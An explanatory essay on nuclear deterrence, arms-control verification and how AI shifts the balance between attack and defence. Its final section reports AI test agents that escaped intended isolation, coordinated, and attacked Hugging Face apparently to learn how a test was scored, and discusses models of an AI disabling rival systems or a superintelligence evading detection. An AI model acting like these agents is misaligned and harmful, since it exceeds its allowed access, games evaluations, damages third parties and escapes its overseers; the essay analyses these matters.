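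The paradox was most awkward in Europe, where the United States had promised to defend its allies but expected to lose a conventional war against the larger Soviet-led armies. It was hard to believe that an American president would sacrifice New York for West Berlin. Schelling told Kennedy in 1961 that if fighting over Berlin went badly, he should use a few nuclear weapons to increase the shared risk of general war, not to win battles. A threat to start something that nobody can fully control may be credible even though a threat of deliberate suicide is not. Jervis accepts that American protection of Europe therefore relied on some chance of an accidental nuclear war, and that removing that chance would also have weakened the protection.

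Nuclear weapons did not end all fighting between large powers. American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots there. If China was already a great power, the great-power peace began in 1953, not 1945. Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons.

### Did the superpowers accept that they were vulnerable?

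In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis argued that once both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, neither could win a war and extra weapons meant little. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. Jervis expected it to bring peace between the superpowers, few crises, and political outcomes that depended little on who had the larger arsenal. But if both governments understood this, it is hard to see why they spent so much on accurate missiles, missile defences and hunting each other's submarines.

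Brendan Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that the nuclear competition made sense because the stalemate was fragile. According to the reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, Green thinks a nuclear advantage could give a state leverage in a crisis, reassure its allies and strain its rival's economy. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States also competed through the arms talks of the 1980s and early 1990s, where it successfully used the idea of "strategic stability" to tip the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union.

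*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) found that the United States had considerable success in tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, which most analysts had thought almost impossible to find. American forces could listen for Soviet submarines in the narrow waters they had to pass through to reach the open ocean.

The Soviets knew they were falling behind. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, complained that small children played with computers in the United States while the Soviet Defence Ministry did not have one in every office. In the roundtable, Long cites estimates that the Soviet Union was spending 16 to 25 per cent of its national output on the military competition, compared with at most 7 or 8 per cent in the United States. In the 1980s a senior adviser to the Soviet Defence Ministry calculated that the land-based missile force could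 hit only 80 targets in retaliation, though planners thought 200 were necessary. Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984, feared a surprise attack and ordered a large intelligence effort to detect preparations for one.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press also criticize Jervis, but they date the problem differently. They think the stalemate was real in the later decades of the Cold War, and that by the mid-1960s neither side could have disarmed the other. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that the stalemate has since weakened because more accurate weapons threaten silos and better sensors make nuclear forces harder to hide.

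In his reply in the roundtable, Jervis concedes that he underestimated how much American leaders wanted to escape from mutual vulnerability, and that he wrongly assumed the Soviets could easily keep their forces safe. But he points out that Soviet planners had to assume American sensors and weapons would work well, while American planners could not safely rely on that. He also says that leaders on both sides still treated all-out war as an unimaginable disaster when they took positions, bargained and handled crises. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

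Jervis seems right about what restrained Washington. Soviet planners may have wanted to hit 200 targets, but it is hard to imagine an American president accepting the loss of 80. Leitenberg (2026) similarly argues that either side could still have devastated the other's economy after any plausible loss of weapons. The critics have the better case about Moscow. A government that doubts it can retaliate after an attack has a reason to launch early, even if its enemy would never dare to strike.

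Like Germany in 1914, the Soviet Union in the 1980s expected to grow weaker. Gorbachev responded with reform at home, and the country broke up in 1991 without a war against its rival. Its nuclear weapons probably helped by making foreign conquest unlikely even as it declined. But Long notes that a more hawkish leader might have reacted very differently to the prospect of losing the ability to retaliate.

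### Could the long peace be luck?

The superpowers avoided war with each other for the 46 years from 1945 to 1991, but this is weaker evidence that deterrence worked than it may seem, because great-power wars were never very frequent. If the chance of one had been 2 per cent a year throughout, the chance of getting through those 46 years without one would still have been 39 per cent (0.98^46 ≈ 0.39). At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 9 per cent. Ruling out an annual risk of 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take nearly 150 years of peace.

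Aaron Clauset tested a broader version of the question in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He examined the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Nineteen began before 1940 and only five afterwards. He then simulated many histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, and found that quiet periods like the postwar one were not unusual. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

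Bear Braumoeller reached a similarly sceptical conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019), which examines how often states use force separately from how deadly their wars become. He found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very large. States started fewer conflicts with one another after the Cold War, but not during it, which weakens the case that nuclear deterrence caused a general decline in war.

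Other statisticians do find a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes an analysis of battle deaths that puts the most likely turning point at 1950, although 1939 and 1965 are also plausible. *Pi-Change* (2026) finds breaks at the two world wars and takes them as support for a long peace. But its method assumed in advance that breaks were especially likely in 1914 and 1939, so the finding adds little independent evidence.

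The sceptics have not shown that nothing changed. A follow-up paper, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019), acknowledges that the small number of wars makes any real change hard to detect. Its data also cover all wars between states, while deterrence theory is mainly about wars between nuclear powers. The statistics are consistent with a large fall in the risk of great-power war and with no fall at all, so the case for deterrence has to rest mostly on records of what leaders feared and decided.

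Even if the risk did fall, nuclear weapons may not be the reason. The political scientist John Mueller thought that memories of the Second World War and the superpowers' satisfaction with what they had won in it were enough to prevent another world war. Jervis answered that nuclear weapons made an important difference, because neither side could protect itself from them and so neither could win. Kennedy's caution over Cuba supports Jervis, though we can't know how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons.

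### Two superpowers or many equal powers

Several other countries acquired nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but the United States and the Soviet Union always owned the great majority of them. Each also led a bloc of allies and had considerable control over it. The system as a whole had no hegemon, but the Soviet Union was one within its own bloc. When Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956 and reforms in Czechoslovakia in 1968, the United States did not intervene.

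Having only two leading powers simplified deterrence. Waltz argued that each could match the other from its own resources, without relying on allies who might change sides. The newsletter *Variable MADness* points out that Jervis's confidence in mutual assured destruction depended on this distribution of power as well as on the weapons. The Soviet Union struggled to keep up, which shows that even two powers may not stay evenly matched.

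Protecting a force by adding missiles becomes much harder as the number of powers grows. In the earlier example, each missile carries one warhead with a 0.8 chance of destroying a silo. With two equal powers, a force of 100 leaves about 20 missiles after an all-out attack. If there are three equal powers and each wants to keep 20 after a joint attack by the other two, each needs 500. The two attackers could then send 1,000 warheads, or two for each silo, and 4 per cent of the 500 missiles would survive. With four powers, each would need 2,500. This is a worst case, because the attackers would have to trust each other while they emptied their own silos. But military planners often prepare for the worst case, and the missiles that one power adds as a precaution look like a threat to the others.

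This may already be happening. China is building up its arsenal, and in 2023 the Pentagon expected it to have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035. Lieber and Press (2023) warn in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* that if the United States plans to retaliate only against enemy weapons and not cities, it will need a very large arsenal and will probably set off a three-way arms race.

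Submarines that nobody can find would largely solve the problem of facing a larger number of missiles, because their survival does not depend on how many the attackers have. But they would not help a victim identify its attacker. Brodie thought it absurd that a country might not know who had attacked it, partly because there were then only two or three first-rank powers. Schelling noted that with three or more powers, one might secretly provoke a war between two others, a possibility the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns had studied. If several hostile states had submarines at sea, a missile launched from the middle of the ocean could belong to any of them.

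## How nuclear rivals counted each other's weapons

Balancing and deterrence depend on knowing what a rival has. A state may miss a real threat, or see one that doesn't exist and build weapons it doesn't need or even attack. In the 1950s the United States twice greatly overestimated Soviet forces.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet Union showed foreign observers its new long-range bomber, the Bison. The Soviets probably had only ten. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past again in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since some planes in any air force are always under repair, analysts inferred that up to 40 were in service.

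By 1956 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 800 heavy bombers in 1960. American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields that summer, and analysts became better at using the evidence they had. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) acknowledged that Soviet bomber forces had again grown more slowly than forecast.

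In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev later boasted that the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles. The United States' forecasts of the Soviet missile force, which the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces year by year, were even less accurate than its bomber forecasts.

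| Date of estimate | American estimate of Soviet forces | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 220 heavy bombers by mid-1957 | About 65–85 |
| 1956 | 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960 | Probably under 200 |
| December 1957 | 500 ICBMs by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 ICBM launchers at the time | 4 |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the figure of four. RussianSpaceWeb lists six launch pads, including two at the test range. The United States had about forty ICBMs by then.

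Soviet secrecy explains much of the error. Analysts found almost no evidence of missile bases but reasoned that this did not prove there were none. Self-interest also played a part. In 1960 the US Air Force, which would gain most from a large missile threat, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Even the lowest estimate was far too high. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* points out this link between the services' interests and their estimates.

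To prove that the missiles did not exist, the Americans had to look everywhere they might be. The U-2s had photographed the test ranges but few of the other likely sites, and the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. Within a year, satellites had covered enough of the country to show that most suspected bases were not missile bases. Analysts had been roughly right about the shorter-range missiles, and the new estimate, Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), still put 250 to 300 launchers for them in the Soviet Union, most within range of Europe.

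*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on both episodes, argues that fear of a missile gap brought American ICBMs forward by about five years. The five-year figure is a guess, since both countries were already developing ICBMs. But the Americans had certainly misread Soviet intentions as well as numbers. Khrushchev could have built many more missiles but chose not to.

The correction reassured Washington, but the photographs behind it also made an American first strike more practical, because they showed how few missiles the Soviets had and where they were. During the Berlin crisis of September 1961, a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, sketched a plan for a small surprise attack that might destroy most of the Soviet long-range force. Kennedy did not use the plan.

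### Satellites, inspectors and lists

The Soviet government at first denounced spy satellites. It dropped the complaint in 1963, when its own satellites were photographing the United States.

The superpowers later made this spying part of their agreements. In 1972 the SALT I agreement froze the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Neither had to trust the other or stop competing. John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that the Nixon administration wanted the ABM Treaty partly to make war less likely and partly to gain an advantage.

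Satellite images showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I therefore limited launchers, and both sides kept fitting their missiles with multiple warheads, which made a first strike more tempting. Limiting only the weapons that rivals can count may push them to compete in areas that neither can monitor.

Satellites revealed some cheating. In 1983 American analysts found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. Krasnoyarsk partly supports this, since the United States protested for years but kept the treaty. Verification, or checking whether another party is keeping its word, deters cheating only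 if the cheater expects some consequence.

Missiles on trucks were harder to count from space than missiles in silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles, many of them mobile, and satellites alone could not confirm that they were gone. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the two sides came to accept inspectors. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most secret factories. The final treaty let each side keep a permanent watch on one missile factory in the other's country. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans used a sensor that could tell them apart without revealing how the permitted one worked.

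The START treaty of 1991 also required each side to list in detail how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had and where it based them. Inspectors made short-notice visits to check the lists. They did not need to see everything, because a single unlisted missile would be evidence of cheating. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host covered to hide their design.

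### What nobody could count

Silos, submarines and large bombers take years to build and are hard to mistake for anything else. Stored warheads are small, and storage bunkers look much alike. No treaty between the superpowers limited their total warhead stocks, so either side could take warheads out of storage and load them onto missiles that had room for more.

Biological weapons were even harder to count, because a vaccine factory looks much the same in a satellite photograph whatever it is making. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States had already given up its own. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed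 more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they did not learn the programme's scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

*Are you really in a race?* suggests that Soviet leaders cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention partly because they assumed the Americans would too. If so, inspections might have reassured them. But leaders who simply wanted the weapons would have been just as tempted to cheat, because they had little chance of being caught. In 1991 the United States opposed stronger checks, mainly to protect secrets in its biodefence programme.

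### Why arms control is rare

Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also show an enemy how to attack. Coe and Vaynman think this problem explains why states so rarely agree to limit weapons.

In a simplified version of their model, one state might build weapons in secret while another watches. The secret programme costs *k* and has a chance *s* of succeeding before the next check. Success would be worth *G* more to the cheat than open rivalry, while keeping the agreement is worth *D* more than open rivalry. If the monitor detects an unfinished programme with probability *m*, cheating does not pay as long as

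[*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*]*D* ≥ *sG* − *k*.

The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose, since the agreement ends if the weapons appear or the monitor finds the programme. Weapons that a state can build quickly need closer watching. If *D* is 20, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, the monitor needs at least an 11 per cent chance of detecting the programme when *s* is 0.1, and about a 31 per cent chance when *s* is 0.2.

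If inspections good enough to reach 31 per cent would also reveal how to destroy the inspected state's forces, that state will refuse them. The monitor will accept nothing less, so the two sides reach no agreement. Without this conflict, a deal is always possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

A country loses little by letting a rival's satellites count its missile silos, because the rival already knows where they are. A mobile launcher is safe only while nobody can find it, and a rival that could follow it everywhere to keep count could also destroy it. START therefore let each side ask the other, a limited number of times a year, to display mobile missiles at their bases for satellites to photograph, after which the launchers could drive away. This worked because a count of launchers stays useful for months, while a launcher's position may be out of date within hours.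 Similarly, a rival can count submarines in port without being able to find them at sea.

Coe and Vaynman also apply the argument to the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces partly because inspectors would see how few supplies they had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The same reasoning suggests that cyber weapons are harder to limit than warships, because they are not large objects and may look like civilian software, a difficulty that also arises with AI.

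Their most troubling case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and security service. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took his secrecy as evidence that he was hiding weapons and invaded in 2003. Better inspections might not have prevented the war, since American leaders had other reasons for wanting him gone, but they would have removed its main public justification.

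Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks the question of why adversaries would negotiate at all comes first. The end of New START gives some support to both views.

### After New START

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, *New New START or New Finish?* (Lewis and Stein 2022) discussed the problem of holding inspections during a war. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, complaining that the United States wanted to inspect bomber bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Coe and Vaynman would expect this, although the complaint may have been a pretext for pressuring Washington over Ukraine. Putin said Russia would still respect the treaty's limits.

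The treaty expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Donald Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement. His administration wanted an agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but by December they had not begun negotiating limits. Weisiger's question matters more here, because the governments could still have used the old inspection methods but did not agree to do so.

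No treaty now gives American or Russian inspectors access to each other's nuclear forces. International inspectors still check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to make them, but they don't count anybody's warheads. Satellites still monitor silos, ports and airfields, though New START's ban on hiding weapons from them no longer applies. Satellites also can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so either country could add warheads to its existing missiles without building anything visible to satellites. Many American land-based missiles, for example, carry one warhead but have room for more.

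China has never accepted limits or inspections on its nuclear weapons. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) explains that China resists a three-way treaty with Russia and the United States. American officials estimated China's arsenal at a little over 600 warheads in 2024, while the other two countries each had several thousand.

A third arsenal makes it harder to agree on fair limits. Suppose Russia insists on at least as many warheads as the United States, and the United States insists on at least as many as Russia and China combined. Both demands can be met only if China has none. Errors in counting also add up. If American analysts might have missed 100 warheads in each rival's arsenal, cautious planners will allow for 200.

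In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos under construction in China, but they could not tell which would hold missiles. In 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had filled more than 100. This uncertainty helps to protect the Chinese force, because an attacker has to aim at empty silos as well as full ones. Inspectors could find out which silos are full, but China has more to lose from inspections than a country with thousands of warheads does. Khrushchev was in a similar position when satellites found his four missiles.

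## Attack and defence among actors with advanced AI

Armies had owned machine guns for decades by 1914, yet most generals misjudged how much they would help defenders. AI is harder to judge because its military uses are newer and still changing. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) suggests starting with how AI will give both sides more of what they already have, such as drones and tools for finding software flaws, because the effects of entirely new weapons are very hard to predict. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), a more technical paper, examines who benefits when both sides' capabilities grow together, and finds that in several kinds of conflict attackers gain first and defenders gain later.

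### More of everything

Almost all software contains flaws that an intruder could use. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day when an attacker knows about it and the defender does not, because the defender has had no days to repair it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds some of them at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10, the attacker has about 9 zero-days, because the two sides will rarely find the same flaw. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

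Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker and defender each find *x* of them. If they search independently, the attacker will have, on average, *x*(1 − *x*/*N*) flaws that the defender has missed. This number rises until each side has found half the flaws, and then falls. The defender does better if both sides use similar tools, because they will then tend to find the same flaws.

An invader can exploit a thinly held border in much the same way. Suppose the border has 10 crossing points, at most 10 brigades from each side can fight at each point, and the attacker loses two brigades for each one it destroys. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its brigades evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own in groups of 10. With 10 brigades on each side, the attacker meets a single defending brigade, loses two of its own, and gets 8 through. With 20 or 30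 on each side, 12 get through. With 40, 8 get through, and with 50, none do.

In 1940 Germany avoided much of the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, by invading through Belgium. France had not extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence might have done notably better if both France and Germany had had twice the resources. In 1944 the Allies misled Germany about where they would land in France, so German troops had to guard many beaches. Germany could have defended every likely beach more easily if both sides had had much larger armies, but if both armies had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough soldiers to achieve anything.

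Defenders gain in the end only if they can cover every route an attacker might use, and missile defence probably never can. If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, 2 missiles out of 10 will get through on average, but 20 out of 100 will. The ship can fire only so many interceptors before they get in each other's way. Drones can hover, coordinate and fight several opponents in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might shield a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this plausible but far from certain.

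### A defence that starts late

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask a related question about timing. They imagine that the first powerful AI system to pursue its own goals tries to disable every later one before it can protect itself. They call the question of whether one system or several will survive the polarity problem. Their simplest model applies equally well to states or firms that use AI. The attack succeeds if

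attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how much later the defender starts.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 20, and the defender starts 10 days after the attacker. Both finish on day 30, so the defence is ready just in time. Now suppose AI makes both sides ten times faster, but the defender still starts 10 days after the attacker. The attack is ready on day 3 and the defence on day 12. The defence still takes less time to prepare than the attack, but it fails because the attack is ready a week before the defender starts.

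In general, a late defender can survive a speed-up of at most (attack time − defence time)/lag. In the example this is (30 − 20)/10 = 1, so any speed-up defeats the defender. A defender that started only 2 days late could survive a fivefold speed-up but not a tenfold one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect shorter lags if more projects compete, because the gaps between them will be smaller.

An AI system that could win might still not attack. It may not know whether it is ahead, and if it is behind, a rival could destroy it while it prepares an attack instead of a defence. It may also fear punishment if it fails. More rivals make victory less likely, because the attacker has to beat all of them. With an independent 80 per cent chance of beating each rival, it would have only about a 41 per cent chance of beating all four if there were four. But if the rivals run the same software, one flaw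 might defeat them all, and extra rivals would add little protection.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would prefer several AI systems to survive rather than one. If each has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single winner will probably not share them. Among many survivors, about one in ten would, and people could ally with those. They concede that having several survivors could be worse for people if the systems kept fighting one another. The argument also relies on the systems turning out differently. If their makers all used similar methods, the systems might all fail in the same way.

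### Flaws found faster than people fix them

In the polarity model, an actor completes a defence once, but software defenders have to keep working. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine common arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. For example, attackers need only one success and choose their targets and timing, while defenders design and monitor their own networks and can put several barriers in an intruder's way. Lohn considered how AI might affect each argument and found no single answer.

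CSET, Lohn's research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if it reliably did the work that now overwhelms them and if they could keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. A report from the think tank CNAS (2025) found that AI had historically helped defenders but that more autonomous systems might favour attackers. In CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), Lohn warned that attackers who adapt and work on a large scale could defeat layered defences.

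In 2026 defenders had trouble keeping up with the number of software flaws being found. In April the AI company Anthropic began letting selected organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, and that progress was now limited mainly by how fast people could check, report and repair them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed across all software that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025.

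Repairs have been much slower. Five months into Anthropic's project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8 per cent of all findings. Only 9.8 per cent had reached the software's maintainers. Many of the others still needed a person to check them, so these figures don't show how often repairs fail. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been fixed, and complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail for others to judge its results.

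Even urgent repairs can take months, and rushing them is risky. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are already using. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that hurried repairs may have caused the outages that Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase and others suffered in one week of November.

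With AI, attackers may need much less time to exploit a software flaw. An older study cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) found that people took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents could do this before the fix was public, knowing only roughly what the flaw was about. In the polarity model's terms, attack time has fallen sharply, but defence time still depends on people testing and installing fixes.

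This also changes Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, because they assume that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If each side finds *x* of the *N* flaws and the defender repairs only a fraction *f* of those it finds, the attacker is left with *x*(1 − *fx*/*N*) usable flaws. For example, if each side finds 90 flaws out of 100 and the defender repairs a tenth of what it finds, the attacker has about 82 usable flaws, compared with 9 if the defender repaired them all. If *f* is below one half, more searching by both sides helps the attacker until they have found every flaw. The danger may be temporary, since *f* will rise as repairs catch up.

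In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of the flaws discovered with AI. It also reported that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping research more than attacks. But two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Even 1 per cent may be enough to do serious damage if it includes flaws in widely used software.

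Defenders could escape much of this race by writing software with far fewer flaws. A formal proof shows mathematically, in a form a computer can check, that a program always does what its specification requires. Once programmers have proved that code is free of a certain kind of flaw, an attacker cannot find one by using better AI. AI can help write these proofs, but organisations will keep running old software for years. A proof also does not protect against a mistake in the specification or an employee who gives away a password.

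AI research on encryption could help attackers or defenders. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects internet traffic, so in August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published its first standards for algorithms meant to resist such machines. AI might help prove that the new algorithms are secure, or find a way to break them.

If researchers published a weakness in the new codes, defenders could respond. But a government that found a weakness might keep it secret and read its rivals' messages for years. Replacing the code later would not protect messages the government had already copied.

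### Disease and physical force

Biology may favour attackers for longer than software does. A software company can send a fix to a million computers overnight, but people have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and deliver it to each patient. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, which was a record, and much of the world waited longer for doses. Even if AI could design a vaccine in a day, most of that delay would remain. Defenders can save time by preparing measures that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of protective masks.

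The Course Correct, a blog that discusses risks from AI and biotechnology, points out that a contagious weapon may also infect the attacker's own population. That gives most governments a strong reason not to use one, but a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible may not care.

Physical force changes more slowly. AI may design a better drone in hours, but a state still needs factories and materials to build it and a way to get it to the battlefield. Oceans and mountains also remain obstacles. These delays affect both sides, but they give a defender time to notice new weapons and copy them.

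Some pessimists think success in one of these fields could be enough for an AI system to take control of the world, so defenders would have to stop it in all of them. If defenders had an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping it in each of three fields, their chance of stopping it in all three would be only 73 per cent. But this calculation applies only if one success is enough, and an attacker may need several in a row. Breaking into a military network, for example, does not by itself give an intruder control of the weapons or the ability to govern the people those weapons threaten.

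### Attackers that are not states

Offence-defence theory is mostly about governments, but Lohn's study also lists criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill-seekers and insiders among the attackers in cyberspace. Terrorists have usually lacked technical skill, and even capable criminals are limited by how many skilled people they can recruit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that AI could remove this limit and allow far more attacks. Organisations that are slow to adopt new defences are most at risk. States can also use criminals as proxies, which makes it harder for victims to know whom to blame.

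In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, launched a large attack that no person or government had ordered. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, so smaller details may be wrong.

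The damage was limited. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached some internal data and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Fortune (2026) reported that the intrusion also affected another company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

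The defender's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack data. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers. Defenders often have to obey laws and usage rules that attackers ignore, and here the rules delayed them in an emergency. Acting legally also has advantages for defenders, such as help from the police and outside specialists.

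The incident is a poor test of whether attack or defence is stronger, because the agents were not trying to do as much damage as possible and Hugging Face was not defending a military network. But it shows that an AI developer can launch an attack by accident. Schelling's model of surprise attack included the chance that one side would strike without good reason. If agents from one country broke into another country's military systems, the victim might not believe it was an accident.

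### When detection deters

An attack can be easy but not worthwhile. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* if undetected and lose *L* if caught. Attacking is not worthwhile if the chance of detection is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *G*, a detection rate just above 10 per cent is enough to make attacking a losing choice on average. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell have studied such attackers, who cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught.

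The security writer Richard Bejtlich pointed out in 2009 that a defender may need to notice only one sign of an intruder. If each step of an attack has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving the attacker away, an attack of 20 steps has a 64 per cent chance of detection, and one of 50 steps has a 92 per cent chance. Attacks with more steps should therefore be harder to hide. Another security analyst, David Bianco, called this the attacker's dilemma. It reverses the usual complaint that defenders have to succeed every time.

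The Hugging Face attack partly supports this argument. The company detected the intruders, but only after they had moved through several of its systems over a weekend. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were involved. A victim cannot punish an attacker it cannot identify, and Hugging Face might have waited much longer to learn who was responsible if OpenAI had kept quiet.

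Critics reply that the attacker's dilemma would not restrain a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. The dilemma assumes that the victim survives, can punish the attacker, and can watch the places where an attack might begin. A superintelligence might invent weapons nobody knew to look for, or move its resources underground or into space. It might also care little about punishment that could not destroy it.

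This is a serious objection if one superintelligence faces much weaker rivals. If several actors had systems of similar ability, those systems could also look for hidden preparations, though a new kind of attack might work before anyone recognised it. Even a leading critic of the dilemma accepts that it might hold before superintelligence arrives, or if everyone agreed not to build it. Detection and punishment therefore give the most protection while AI systems are too weak to escape them.

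### More than one balance

The Course Correct argues that there is no single balance between attack and defence, because the balance depends on who is fighting, where, and for what. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, similarly note that one AI system can favour attackers in some uses and defenders in others. They also think attackers often have an advantage, because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole society.

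Two rivals have a separate balance between attack and defence for each direction of attack. Suppose country A must spend $3 to overcome each dollar of B's defences, but B needs only $1 to overcome $6 of A's. A is poor at attacking and even worse at defending, so it may prefer to strike first. The Course Correct multiplies the two ratios for a combined measure, here 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. A result below 1 means that attack has the advantage for the pair. If A improved its defences until B had to spend $1 to overcome each dollar of them, the result would rise to 3, and both would have more reason to defend.

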